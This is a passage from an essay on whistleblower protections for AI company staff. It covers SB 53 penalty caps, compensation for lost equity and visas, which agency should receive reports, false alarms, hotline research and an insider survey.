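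A harder problem for AI is that an employee who reports a legal but dangerous release would get no reward, because there would be no fine to take a share of. Even when a company has broken the law, the reward may be small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. The reward might therefore replace about one year's equity, which is roughly $245,000 to $317,000.

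An employee who expects a share of a €600 million penalty might wait for a small breach to become a serious one before reporting it. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but a delay that lets a company release an unsafe model is more dangerous than one that costs investors money.

The federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, though Legal 500 notes that staff could still use the False Claims Act if a developer defrauded the government. In New York City, council speaker Julie Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

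For reports of danger, compensating whistleblowers for their losses would make more sense than offering them a reward. Ganz and Koch want laws to state that compensation includes lost equity, and to let foreign staff stay in the country temporarily if they lose a work visa because they reported. Money alone would not help an engineer who had to leave the United States before her case reached court.

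### Who should receive the report

If Larkfield's evaluator sends her log to an office that usually handles unpaid wage claims, the official who opens it may not know what a test prompt is. Ganz and Koch therefore want any agency that receives whistleblower reports about AI to have technical experts or quick access to them. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the recipient, provided it kept its role of collecting information from frontier developers.

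A specialised office may receive only a few serious reports a year, which would be a poor use of scarce experts. The office could also come under political pressure. Wiblin makes a similar objection to a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, under which only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt dangerous training. He calls this a single point of failure and suggests giving state attorneys general the same power.

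Legislators could avoid both problems by letting several authorities receive reports and giving them one shared technical team. The federal bill instead sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor and puts no agency in charge of investigating the danger itself. Under the bill, the evaluator could win back her job without anyone examining the missing batch.

### Candour and false alarms

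Safety researchers need to be able to share half-formed worries. If any message might end up with a regulator, staff may write less down and managers may show test results to fewer people. OpenAI's research leaders appealed to this need for trust when they defended the October dismissals, but the dismissed researchers argued that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer told the New York hearing the company had strong policies against retaliation, although she had not been involved in the decision.

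Companies can reduce the first kind of fear by handling reports well themselves. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at about a thousand listed American companies, using records from the hotline provider NAVEX. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

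A busy hotline is not usually a sign of a company in trouble. But well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and most hotline reports concern ordinary workplace problems. The study gives a developer good reason to welcome reports about staff conduct, expenses or false records, but it cannot show that more reports would prevent a catastrophe.

The harm from false alarms depends mostly on who receives them. Suppose Larkfield, a company with 2,000 staff, has five real hidden problems. In one year, someone reports four of them, and 1% of staff report in good faith a danger that turns out not to exist. Investigators would receive 24 reports, four of them correct. If each took three working days to check, that would be 72 days, or about a third of one investigator's year. An authority could easily spare that time to find four real problems. If all 24 reports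 went to newspapers instead, Larkfield would face 20 false stories, and readers might stop believing the true ones.

An employee who expects dismissal might also file a report to protect herself. California already presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain reports, and Ganz and Koch want AI laws to do the same. The company can still rebut the presumption, which should be easy if it recorded her poor performance before she reported anything. It will be harder if, as Korbak says happened to him, the company puts nothing in writing.

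There is little direct evidence of what AI staff think. *Call on AI companies*, a post supporting the campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The post does not give the number of people who held each view, and a campaign may attract the unhappiest staff.

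AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and which channels they would use. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI does not appear to have published any results. Because participation is voluntary, the survey could overstate distrust if angry employees are the most likely to respond, or understate it if frightened ones stay away.
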